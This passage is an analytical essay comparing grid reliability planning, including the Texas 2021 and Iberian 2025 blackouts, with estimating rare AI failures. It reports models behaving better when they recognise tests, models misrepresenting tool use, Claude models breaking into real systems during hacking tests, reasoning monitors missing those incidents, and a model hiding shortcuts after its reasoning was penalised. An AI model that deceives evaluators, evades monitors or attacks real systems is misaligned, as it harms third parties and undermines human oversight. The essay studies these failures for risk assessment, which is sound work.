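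All these methods need someone to specify the failure in advance and supply realistic inputs. They can estimate the rate of a known failure with far fewer trials, but they can't replace the 30 million trials for a failure that nobody has thought of.

### Why the rate in use may differ

The most realistic way to choose inputs is to take them from earlier use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes conversations that users had with the previous model, removes identifying information, and has the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then count instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior. For GPT-5.4, the team finalized its forecasts before looking at the rates in real use, although it had improved the procedure after the model's release.

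Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. When a rate changed by at least half between models, the forecasts got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a test of deliberately difficult prompts. But overall they were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor.

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, a 21-fold error. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real software. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

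That is good evidence that one chat model's conversations can be used to test the next. It is weaker evidence for a model with new abilities, because people will give it tasks that the old conversations don't contain. Small changes in instructions can also change the failure rate. In UK AI Security Institute tests included in the GPT-6 Astra system card, the model attacked targets outside its simulated hacking exercises in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

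Labs usually can't share private conversations with outside evaluators, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues also tried a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. With it, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, so outsiders can still learn something useful about ordinary chat, though perhaps not about agents.

Models also change quickly. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) 75 days later, on November 17. Collecting 30 million observations in that time would require 400,000 a day. A popular service has that much traffic, but collecting the evidence this way would expose its users to the risk, and part of the evidence would be out of date when the next model arrived.

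### When a model recognizes a test

A model may behave differently if it recognizes a test, whereas weather isn't affected by a forecaster watching it. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labeled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated Codex tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. In separate tests by Apollo Research, an organization that looks for deceptive behavior in AI, the rate was between 41% and 51%. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which summarizes the November system card, reports that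 GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of such awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

The effect on the 3/n bound depends on which trials the model recognizes. Suppose it recognizes a share a of them and always behaves well when it does. Only the remaining trials provide evidence, so the bound becomes

```
p ≤ 3 / ( n · (1 − a) )
```

The bound rises by only about a tenth if a is 9.6%, but a hundredfold if a is 99%. The overall share can also be misleading, because the model may recognize a test most easily when the task offers a chance to do serious harm. It may also recognize a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

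Some evidence suggests that recognizing a test does change a model's behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and covers one added line in one artificial task.

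The bias can also go the other way. GPT-6 Astra often considered that the hacking exercises might be simulations, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its behavior. If the model attacked outside targets only because it believed they were fake, the test results overstate the danger. A company therefore can't correct for models recognizing tests by multiplying every measured rate by the same factor.

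### Estimating the size of the loss

Even if the company knew the exact failure rate, it would still need to know how bad each failure would be, and AI has no agreed counterpart to the value of lost load. The severity levels in OpenAI's system card rank misbehavior by how strongly a reasonable user would object, but they don't show how many level 3 failures are as bad as one level 4 failure.

Insurers usually separate how often losses occur from how large they are. *Dark Speculation* (2025) applies a simple version of this approach to AI. If λ is the average number of incidents per year and Z is the loss from one incident, then

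```
expected loss per year = λ · E[Z]
```

The average loss E[Z] is hard to estimate when a few incidents cause most of the damage. Suppose 99% of incidents cost $100,000 and 1% cost $1 billion. The true average is about $10.1 million. But a record of 50 incidents has a 61% chance of containing none of the large ones, and its average would then be $100,000, about a hundred times too low.

The assumed shape of the distribution can hide the same problem. *Dark Speculation* mentions the exponential distribution as one of the simplest choices for Z. Under that distribution, only about 1 in 22,000 incidents causes a loss more than ten times the average, compared with 1 in 100 in the example with $1 billion losses.

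Quantitative risk models try to estimate a loss from its causes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) divides a danger into scenarios. For each, it estimates how often someone starts the sequence of events, how likely the sequence is to succeed, and how much harm follows. It applies this method to cyberattacks that use AI. As a hypothetical example, 1,000 attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success and $1 million of harm if it succeeds, would give an expected loss of $10 million a year.

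If each of the three estimates could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the answer could be anywhere from about $370,000 to $270 million. The model still shows which estimate most needs improving. Cyberattack losses are also relatively easy to estimate because victims can often put a price on the damage. *Dark Speculation* notes that it is hard even to describe what an attack with a biological weapon would look like. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) judges that risk modeling for advanced AI is still at an early stage compared with risk modeling in other safety-critical industries.

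### Rough probabilities or ranges

The best argument for using rough probabilities is that the company has to set a budget for reviewers anyway, and that budget implies a probability of failure even if the company refuses to estimate one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, adds that numbers let people compare AI with other dangers, set measurable limits and see where experts disagree. Some decisions don't need the probability. If two safeguards cost the same and guard against the same failure, the company should choose the one that stops it more often.

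But a single number can obscure how little the company knows. Suppose the agent in the reviewer example handles 1,000 tasks a day. Review is then worthwhile if the chance of a disaster per task is above about 1 in 2.25 million. A company with 54,218 clean trials can conclude only that the chance is probably between zero and 1 in 18,000. It would need almost seven million clean trials to show that it could safely drop the reviewers.

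The range is still useful because the two possible mistakes differ in cost as much as they did for plant C in the blackout case. Keeping the reviewers wastes at most $2,000 a day, while dropping them could add about $250,000 a day to the expected loss. A distributionally robust plan would therefore keep them. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* describes a similarly cautious approach, in which the assessor uses the upper confidence bound for the probability of harm.

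A fair objection is that the top of such a range reflects a lack of testing as much as any danger. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound is still high enough to justify almost any safeguard. The range also accounts only for sampling error, not for mistakes like the 21-fold miss for calculator hacking, so a company has to widen it by judgment. A range is still the better guide for a decision as lopsided as the one about reviewers. Rough single estimates are good enough for deciding which failures to study first.

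### Scoring forecasts against incidents

The dispute over whether anyone can estimate these probabilities can be partly tested. Developers could fix the definition of a failure, publish expected failure rates before each release, and later count incidents in real use by the same method. Williams and colleagues have done this for fairly common misbehavior. The same approach could test risk models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends reviewing a model if it predicts a tenfold increase in damage from cyberattacks but yearly loss estimates show no change.

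Squared error is a poor score for forecasts of rare events. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, a forecast of 1 in a billion is 10,000 times too low, but the squared error is almost zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a family of scores for rare events, with a setting that treats overestimates and underestimates differently. Scoring must also account for repairs, because if a company fixes a failure after reading a good forecast, the forecast will look too pessimistic.

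A large AI service can produce enough data to settle a disagreement about failures that are rare per task but occur several times a year. Suppose one forecaster expects a failure in 1 of every 10 million tasks and another expects 1 in every million. Over 10 million tasks, the first expects one failure and the second expects ten. If two occur, that result is about 80 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second. After only 100,000 tasks, both would expect no failures, and seeing none would barely favor either forecast. The same problem arises with a disaster that one forecaster expects once a century and another expects once in a thousand years. Even ten years without one would be 90% likely under the first forecast and 99% likely under the second, too small a difference to settle the disagreement.

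## Whether failures are independent and stay within the modelled range

The 3/n bound from clean trials and the small budgets of robust optimisation both rely on failures being independent. In the one-hour example, suppose each of the four districts has a 5% chance of exceeding its forecast by the full 15 MW. If the districts are independent, the chance of a 60 MW excess is 1 in 160,000, and adding plant C to plant B wastes money. If one heat wave drives demand in all four, the chance is 5%, well above the 2% at which C becomes worthwhile. The records for any single district would look the same in both cases.

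### How correlation changes the total

Take N errors, each with a standard deviation of σ, and let every pair have the same correlation ρ. A correlation of 0 means that the errors have no tendency to rise together, and 1 means that they always do. The standard deviation of their sum is

```
σ·√( N + N(N−1)·ρ )
```

The first N inside the root comes from each error on its own, and the rest comes from pairs. With 174 loads, N(N−1) is 30,102, so even a weak correlation can outweigh everything else. Suppose again that each load is equally likely to fall anywhere within 10 MW of its forecast, and that the operator uses a budget of 13, which covers a total excess of 130 MW:

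| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the total | In MW | Chance that the total exceeds 130 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13σ | 76 | 4% |
| 0.01 | 22σ | 126 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 56σ | 326 | 34% |
| 1 | 174σ | 1,005 | 46% |

The two middle rows assume that the total roughly follows a bell curve. With a correlation of 0.1, the operator would need a budget of about 56 to bring the chance back down to 4%, so the square-root rule for choosing Γ no longer works. For large N, the total's standard deviation is close to N·σ·√ρ, so it grows in proportion to N and adding more loads no longer averages the errors away.

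A correlation of 0.01 is also hard to detect. In 1,000 days of records for two loads, chance typically produces an apparent correlation of about 0.03, positive or negative. Measuring how much the total load varies works better, but the result applies only to the kinds of day in the records. Loads or plants that are nearly independent on ordinary days may fail together on an extreme one.

### The Texas storm of February 2021

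FERC and NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for North America, jointly ran the official inquiry into the Texas storm. Their report, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas and the South Central United States* (2021), found that 1,045 generating units broke down, lost output or failed to start a total of 4,124 times. For more than two days, ERCOT was missing an average of 34,000 MW of generation, nearly half its record winter demand. At the worst point, it ordered utilities to disconnect 20,000 MW of customer demand.

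A rough calculation shows how much a planner who assumes independent failures could underestimate the risk of a large loss. Suppose a grid has 500 plants of 200 MW each, and severe cold gives each plant a 15% chance of being unavailable. The expected loss is 15,000 MW. If the plants fail independently, the standard deviation is about 1,600 MW, so a loss of 34,000 MW is 12 standard deviations above the average and practically impossible. If the correlation between each pair of plants' failures is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 11,400 MW, and the same loss is only 1.7 standard deviations above the average.

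The plants in Texas shared several causes of failure. Freezing equipment accounted for 44% of the outages and fuel problems for 31%, mostly at gas plants. Load shedding made the fuel problems worse, because most of the gas production and processing sites that the inquiry surveyed had no protection from power cuts. Some of the cuts meant to save the grid therefore reduced the supply of gas to its power plants, and with it the generation that operators had left. The unit commitment model doesn't include this effect, since it treats load shedding only as a cost of V per megawatt-hour.

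The failures were correlated and also fell outside the expected range. The inquiry found that 81% of the freeze-related outages happened at temperatures above the minimum the owners said they had designed their units for. A planner who built an uncertainty set from those stated limits would have left out most of these outages.

### Many copies of one model

The plants in Texas at least differed in fuel, age and design, whereas copies of an AI model are identical and share every weakness. Their ordinary mistakes still don't coincide, because each copy works on different requests and its output is partly random. But many copies can fail together if they all meet the same problem at once, such as a faulty software update or a new trick for getting past the safeguards.

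Suppose a company has three copies of a model check every action. In 99% of situations, none of them makes a mistake. In the other 1%, some feature of the situation causes each copy to err 80% of the time. A test of one copy would find an error rate of 0.8%. If the errors were independent, all three copies would be wrong about once in two million actions. They are actually all wrong about once in 195 actions, 10,000 times as often.

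The correlation between two copies in the same situation depends on how much the error rate varies from one situation to another:

```
ρ = Var(p) / [ m·(1 − m) ]
```

Here p is the error rate in a particular situation, and m is its average over all situations. In the example, ρ is about 0.8. If p were 0.8% in every situation, ρ would be zero even though the copies are identical. A company can estimate ρ by giving several copies the same tasks and counting how often they fail together, but the estimate covers only the situations tested.

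Using one company's model to check another's catches fewer errors than it would if the models failed independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company were more alike, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges favored models similar to themselves.

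These measurements come from test questions, and two models may agree on a wrong answer because the question is misleading. They don't measure how often an agent and its monitor would both miss the same dangerous action, but they are a good reason not to estimate that by multiplying the two failure rates.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

An operator who knows that plants can freeze together can add that to the model. This doesn't help if the failure involves something the model leaves out, as happened in Spain and Portugal.

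At 12:33 on April 28, 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts led by engineers from unaffected operators. ENTSO-E's press summary, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), calls the blackout Europe's most severe in more than 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage. Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts the lost demand at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. Restoring power took about 12 hours in Portugal and almost 16 in Spain.

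Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment in every cycle without doing useful work. A surplus raises the voltage. Lightly loaded transmission lines produce reactive power, while suitably controlled generators and devices called shunt reactors absorb it.

Shortly after noon, power and voltage began to swing across the grid. Spain's operator, Red Eléctrica, followed a protocol agreed with its French counterpart, reducing exports and reconnecting lines that it had kept disconnected to hold the voltage down. These steps stopped the swings but left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors by hand when the voltage dipped during the swings. By 12:32, only about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected, and there was no time to switch on the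 rest.

The collapse then took less than half a minute:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of wind and solar plants disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar plants disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW of wind and solar plants disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |

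Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power and reduced the power flowing through nearby lines, which raised the voltage further and caused more plants to disconnect. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt lines, and according to Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*, generators were allowed to switch off at 435 or 440, so the margin for error was small.

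Just before the blackout, Spain had more than 7,000 MW of reserve available within about 15 minutes, according to a government committee's report published by La Moncloa, the prime minister's office. The rules required enough to replace the largest unit, about 1,000 to 1,100 MW. The available reserve was over three times the output lost in the first three disconnections, but the grid needed something to absorb reactive power within seconds. Automatic load shedding also worked as designed, and the committee concluded that it probably made the voltage problem worse by again reducing the load on the lines. More inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe, according to a passage from the final report quoted in the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*.

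### The missing power plant

Part of the explanation is a commitment decision from the day before. The committee found that Red Eléctrica had counted on 12 thermal units for the middle of the day, ten of them scheduled specifically to control voltage as conditions changed. On April 27, a gas plant in the south broke down, leaving one unit fewer. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the US-based Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), adds that this was one of only two units designated for the southwest and that Red Eléctrica did not schedule a replacement. The number of large units available to control voltage was then the lowest recorded in 2025.

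Iberdrola and Endesa, the power companies that paid for EPRI's review, have an interest in how blame is divided between plants and the grid operator. But the trade publication Strategic Energy, reporting on the government's findings, also says that nobody replaced the unit.

When the swings began, Red Eléctrica looked for another conventional plant in the south. The fastest one needed an hour and a half to start. At about 12:26, the operator scheduled it for 14:00, and the blackout came seven minutes later. Starting the plant was a first-stage decision, and by then it was too late to make it. This doesn't prove that one more plant would have prevented the blackout, since ENTSO-E's panel found no single root cause.

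Scheduling enough units also did not guarantee that they would perform. Red Eléctrica (2025) says its calculations always assumed that every plant would meet its legal duties on voltage. It argues that conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than required, that some generation disconnected before the voltage reached the legal limit, and that the events went far beyond N-1. The panel agreed that some conventional generators had diverged from the requirements, but also found that the rules did not specify how quickly they had to respond and set no financial penalty for falling short. Most renewable plants had to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they couldn't respond to rising voltage.

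Red Eléctrica's argument about N-1 is therefore correct but only a partial defense. An operator can't treat plants as separate contingencies if the same rules and similar protection settings make them respond badly to the same rise in voltage. Red Eléctrica could also do little to check its assumption during the day. pv magazine reports that the panel found control rooms couldn't see, in real time, the gap between the reactive power the system required and what generators supplied.

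There were warnings in the week before the blackout. On April 22, the voltage in the southwest rose by about 20 kilovolts in less than two minutes, and protective equipment disconnected some grid users. Two days later, it fell equally fast. EPRI therefore calls rapid voltage changes a known risk. But a count of official violations would have shown little, even on the day of the blackout. The panel's full report, *Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (ENTSO-E, 2026), notes that the swings before the blackout broke no criterion on the European incident scale. The scale counts a violation only after 30 seconds, and the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above nominal for only 16 seconds.

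A larger uncertainty budget for demand would not have represented this danger, because the standard robust unit commitment model does not include voltage. Operators usually check voltage in a separate day-ahead simulation and commit extra plants if necessary. A robust version of that check would have needed scenarios in which a voltage-controlling plant was missing, others absorbed too little reactive power, and wind and solar plants disconnected early.

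### Tests that reached real computer systems

In 2026, some of Anthropic's safety tests also went outside the conditions their designers had assumed. In September, the company published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking tests. In each test, the model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's machine. It was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

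| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software. 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional one, downloaded user data and deleted records. |
| An internal research model | Broke into other organizations' accounts but stopped when it realized that they were real. |
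| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organizations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. |

The four incidents were not independent failures, because the same outside partner had built all the tests and included the same false statement about internet access in each. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs, as one would expect from identical copies in the same situation.

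These incidents also show that an average failure rate can be misleading. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access and found the first three incidents, which involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. But when it recreated the misconfigured test in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. The risk was concentrated in a rare combination of circumstances, so more trials of the usual kind would have revealed little about it.

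Anthropic had never run a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real and had no solution within the permitted targets. It had seen milder forms of the same behavior, namely a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing and a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack.

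In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. By September, it thought this reasoning was biased. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions didn't meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped.

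Grid investigators can't repeat an event in this way, for example by rerunning April 28 with another gas plant in the southwest. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes a passage explaining that the panel couldn't establish why some plants had disconnected because their owners had no fault recordings. An AI company that keeps complete transcripts can use reruns to test competing explanations afterward, but the reruns may not reproduce the original outcome. The internal research model stopped its attack in the original run but continued in most of the repeats, so a single good outcome may have been luck.

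In a test relevant to the example with reviewers, Anthropic checked whether new monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have caught the incidents. They missed the one involving Mythos 5 because its reasoning led them to treat its surroundings as simulated, the same mistake that had led the model to act. A company therefore needs to know how often a monitor catches the agent's actual failures, which may be much less often than it catches planted examples.

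Fixing the misconfiguration would not solve the whole problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

### When the plan changes the danger

So far, the uncertainty set has been the same whatever the operator decides. Spain's attempt to stop the swings shows why this can be wrong, because the operator's own measures raised the voltage. Decision-dependent uncertainty means that the range or the probabilities change with the plan. In the robust problem, the set U becomes U(x):

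```
minimise over x    K(x) + [ maximum over d in U(x) of Q(x,d) ]
```

*On Decision-Dependent Uncertainties in Power Systems with High-Share Renewables* (Zhang, Su and Liu, 2025) distinguishes three ways decisions can affect uncertainty. A decision can change the probabilities, determine whether an uncertain event can occur at all, or affect whether and when the operator can observe it.

One of their examples is a price that encourages customers to use less power. Demand is 80 MWh at a price of $25 per MWh. At other prices it is

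```
d = 80·[ 1 + ε·(price − 25)/25 ]      with  −0.5 ≤ ε ≤ −0.2
```

The operator chooses the price but doesn't know ε, which measures how strongly customers respond:

| Price per MWh | Lowest demand | Highest demand |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | 80 MWh | 80 MWh |
| $30 | 72 MWh | 76.8 MWh |
| $50 | 40 MWh | 64 MWh |

A higher price reduces demand but makes it harder to predict. An operator who measured customers' behavior at $30 and then charged $50 would face a range of possible demand five times as wide.

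This also causes trouble for column-and-constraint generation, which keeps a list of damaging scenarios. Suppose the solver starts with a price of $25 and adds demand of 80 MWh to the list. At $50, demand can't exceed 64 MWh, but the solver would still require every plan to serve 80 and might reject the best one. Zhang and colleagues' improved algorithm separates the part of the uncertainty that doesn't depend on the plan, here ε, from the formula that connects the uncertainty to the plan. If the list contains ε = −0.2 instead of 80 MWh, the solver can calculate the right demand for every price.

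They also prove that a blend of two safe plans can be unsafe when the uncertainty set depends on the plan. In an ordinary robust problem with linear constraints, any such blend is safe. An AI company would be wrong to assume that permissions halfway between two tested settings are safe because both settings passed.

The uncertainty an AI company faces from attackers depends on its own decisions, because attackers can adapt to them. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a month by one method and ten by another, and all succeed. A new filter then stops 95% of the attempts by the first method. If attackers don't change their behavior, successful attempts fall from 1,010 to 60. If half of the 950 blocked attempts move to the other method, successful attempts fall only to 535. A company that tested the filter only on last month's attacks would overestimate its benefit.

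People who misuse AI change their methods, whereas the weather doesn't respond to a grid's reserve plan. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how malicious use of Claude had evolved since the company's earlier reports. Anthropic says it used what it learned from each case to strengthen its safeguards, so later attackers face a different system from the one involved in those cases.

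Training can also change what a company can observe. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A company that counted only the shortcuts visible in the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement, because the penalty had also made its measurements less reliable. Google cites this as a reason it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

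A plan can also reduce the uncertainty. New England's operator does this when it limits the output of wind farms, and an AI company does it when it denies an agent access to customer records. Denying access protects the company from every failure that requires it, including those nobody has thought of. The company still has to verify that the limit is in place. Anthropic's test designers meant to exclude the internet from U(x), but the misconfiguration put it back.

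### Protection outside the planned range

Defenders of robust optimisation can reply that a plan can still work outside its uncertainty set. In the New England experiment, some simulated loads fell outside the set, yet the robust plans incurred no penalties in the runs with the smaller variation. One reason is that plants come in fixed sizes, so in the one-hour example, an operator who prepares for an excess of 45 MW commits plant B and gets 50 MW. A robust plan may also put spare capacity where it is useful for other reasons.

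How much this helps depends on how far the outcome falls outside the set. With the scenarios constructed by Van Caelenberg and colleagues, reserve was deliverable in nearly every period when forecast errors stayed within the planned range, but was not deliverable in 40% of the periods when errors went outside it.

The damage from a small miss also matters. With plant B alone, an excess of 51 MW leaves 1 MW unserved, which costs $10,000 if the operator can disconnect a few customers in an orderly way. But if any shortage causes a $50 million blackout, being just outside the set is as bad as being far outside it. Attackers weaken the reply further, because they look for cases the company didn't prepare for.

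Spare protection also has to match the kind of failure that occurs. Spain had 7,000 MW of reserve, far more than the rule required and enough to replace several large plants, but that reserve couldn't hold down the voltage. Similarly, more reviewers to check account deletions would do little about an agent that leaks data through its ordinary replies.

Safeguards that work whatever the cause of a failure are the best candidates for protection outside the modelled range. A properly isolated network would have stopped all four of Anthropic's incidents, regardless of how the models interpreted their surroundings. Anthropic also found that the classifiers it uses to block hacking by Claude Fable 5 would have stopped the three main incidents. But the tests ran without such safeguards, as is standard when measuring hacking ability, so the model's own judgment was the only protection left when the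 isolation failed.

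## What fallbacks and caution cost, and what they protect

Most safeguards that work regardless of what causes a failure also have drawbacks when nothing fails. Since April 30, 2025, two days after the blackout, Spain's grid operator has kept more gas plants running than the market selects to help control the voltage, a practice known there as reinforced operation. Anthropic made a comparable choice in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that diverted almost every biology question to a weaker model. In both cases the drawbacks soon became visible, but the benefit is much harder to measure.

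### The bill for Spain's extra gas plants

Red Eléctrica's *‘Reinforced’ scheduling accounts for 2.34% of total electricity system costs* puts the cost at €422 million from May to October 2025. For a household using 300 kilowatt-hours a month, this came to about three cents a day in October. Redeia's *Red Eléctrica presenta una nueva batería de medidas* (2026), a press release from the operator's parent company, gives a total of €711 million by the end of April 2026. The latest figure is €783 million, of which €267 million arose in 2026, as Vélez (2026), in *Red Eléctrica cifra en 783 millones el coste de la operación reforzada*, reported in mid-September. Subtracting one total from another shows how the monthly cost has changed:

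| Period | Cost | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| May to October 2025 | €422 million | €70 million |
| November and December 2025 | €94 million | €47 million |
| January to April 2026 | €195 million | €49 million |
| May to mid-September 2026 | €72 million | about €16 million |

The operator says the cost is falling significantly, and its figures support this. The figures are approximate because some were originally estimates and may have changed since.

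Reinforced operation is only part of the cost of technical restrictions, which are the changes the operator makes to the market's schedule when the network could not carry it out safely. Red Eléctrica (2026) reports that this cost rose from €724 million in 2021 to €2,057 million in 2024 and €3,347 million in 2025. Reinforced operation accounted for about 15% of the 2025 total and about 40% of the increase over 2024. Prices also contributed to the increase. The operator scheduled 47% more energy for technical restrictions than in 2024 but paid 63% more, because generators charged an average of €165 per MWh when the market price averaged €65.

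The broadest cost figure covers all the services the operator uses to run the system. It reached €4,750 million by mid-November 2026, up 38% on the same period of 2025, according to an industry group cited in El Periódico de la Energía's *Eléctricas y gran industria cifran en 4.750 millones el coste* (2026). The group attributes much of the increase to reinforced operation, which it says has intensified, while the operator says the cost of reinforced operation is falling.

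Part of this dispute is about what to count. Leal (2026), in *Los españoles han pagado 2.000 millones de euros desde el apagón*, reports the consultancy NERA's estimate of €1,940 million, two and a half times the operator's figure. Fernández Gómez and Mosquera López, in *El coste de la “operación reforzada”*, found that technical restrictions added €7.21 more to each megawatt-hour in the months after the blackout than in the months before. The industry group's figures imply demand of about 20 million megawatt-hours a month, so the increase would total nearly €150 million a month, three times the operator's average.

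Red Eléctrica objects that comparisons with 2024 are misleading because the system keeps changing. This is a good objection to the €7.21 figure, which attributes to the blackout everything else that changed at about the same time. The bill for technical restrictions had already almost tripled between 2021 and 2024. But Red Eléctrica's lower figure depends on which plants it counts as reinforcement. Fernández Gómez and Mosquera López note that there are no public technical criteria for when the measure applies or how long it lasts, so outsiders can't easily check that figure.

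### What the extra plants would have to prevent

A rough calculation shows how much protection would justify the cost. If Spain restored the 25,638 MW it had lost at a steady rate over almost 16 hours, about 205,000 MWh went unserved. At the $10,000 per MWh that MISO uses, the loss was about $2 billion. At MISO's system-wide estimate of $36,889, it was about $7.6 billion. Ignoring the difference between euros and dollars, the extra plants would have to reduce the yearly chance of such a blackout by at least:

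| Estimate of yearly cost | At $10,000 per MWh | At $36,889 per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's figures since May 2026, €190 million | 9 percentage points | 2.5 points |
| Operator's average since the blackout, €570 million | 28 points | 7.5 points |
| NERA's estimate, €1,410 million | 69 points | 19 points |

A reduction of 2.5 points would prevent one blackout every 40 years. That is plausible for a grid that has recently collapsed and whose weaknesses are only partly repaired. A reduction of 69 points would mean that, without the extra plants, Spain could expect a national blackout in most years, which is hard to believe. The calculation leaves out Portugal and any smaller failures that the plants prevent, and MISO's estimates are for a one-hour outage. Even so, whether the measure is worthwhile could depend on whether we use the operator's cost figure or NERA's.

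Nobody can directly observe how much the extra plants reduce the risk of another blackout. If the risk without them were 10% a year, Spain would have an 85% chance of avoiding a repeat in the 19 months after the blackout even without them, so the absence of one is weak evidence that the plants helped. Other protections were also improving. The capacity that adjusts its reactive power output on the operator's instructions grew from 14.5 gigawatts at the end of April 2026 to 26 gigawatts by late July. If the grid is safer now, that capacity accounts for some of the improvement.

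Pressure to end the measure has grown. Bloomberg's *EU Calls on Spain to Cut Gas Use for Stability Post-Blackout* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the European Commission called on Spain to stop relying on gas plants for voltage stability and to use better grids, interconnections and storage instead. Bloomberg calculated that the lowest daily output of Spain's gas plants was on average about 40% higher than before the blackout. An analyst it quotes expected the measure to continue because of political concern about security before the 2027 general election. In November, the national regulator cut the operator's incentive payment for 2025 by 84%, citing its increased use of gas and its forecast errors, according to Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026). The operator therefore has a financial reason to avoid excessive caution, as well as a reason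 to avoid another blackout.

Red Eléctrica has said it will continue until regulators put all the new measures into effect, engineers fully understand what caused the abnormal swings, and plants comply with the voltage rules. These conditions are reasonable, but they don't include a numerical threshold for stopping. They also depend partly on other companies. By July 2026, only 17% of Spain's generating plants had applied for and received approval to provide the new voltage service.

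Permanent equipment could replace some of the extra gas plants. The operator estimates that new devices to control voltage and swings could cut the bill for technical restrictions by about 15%, or roughly €500 million a year at the 2025 level. The government has approved €615 million of grid works intended to increase resilience and lower costs, according to the energy ministry (MITECO) statement *El Gobierno aprueba la tercera modificación de aspectos puntales de la planificación*. Running extra gas plants makes more sense as a temporary measure while engineers install such equipment than as a permanent one.

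### Claude Fable 5's broad safeguards

Anthropic faced a similar choice between waiting for a precise protection and starting with a crude one. It released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request and answer for dangerous content. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for developers, describes these safeguards as "deliberately conservative". On every topic related to biology or cybersecurity, the fallback was Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Anthropic's own apps switched to it automatically, but developers who connected their own software to Fable 5 had to enable the fallback and otherwise received a refusal.

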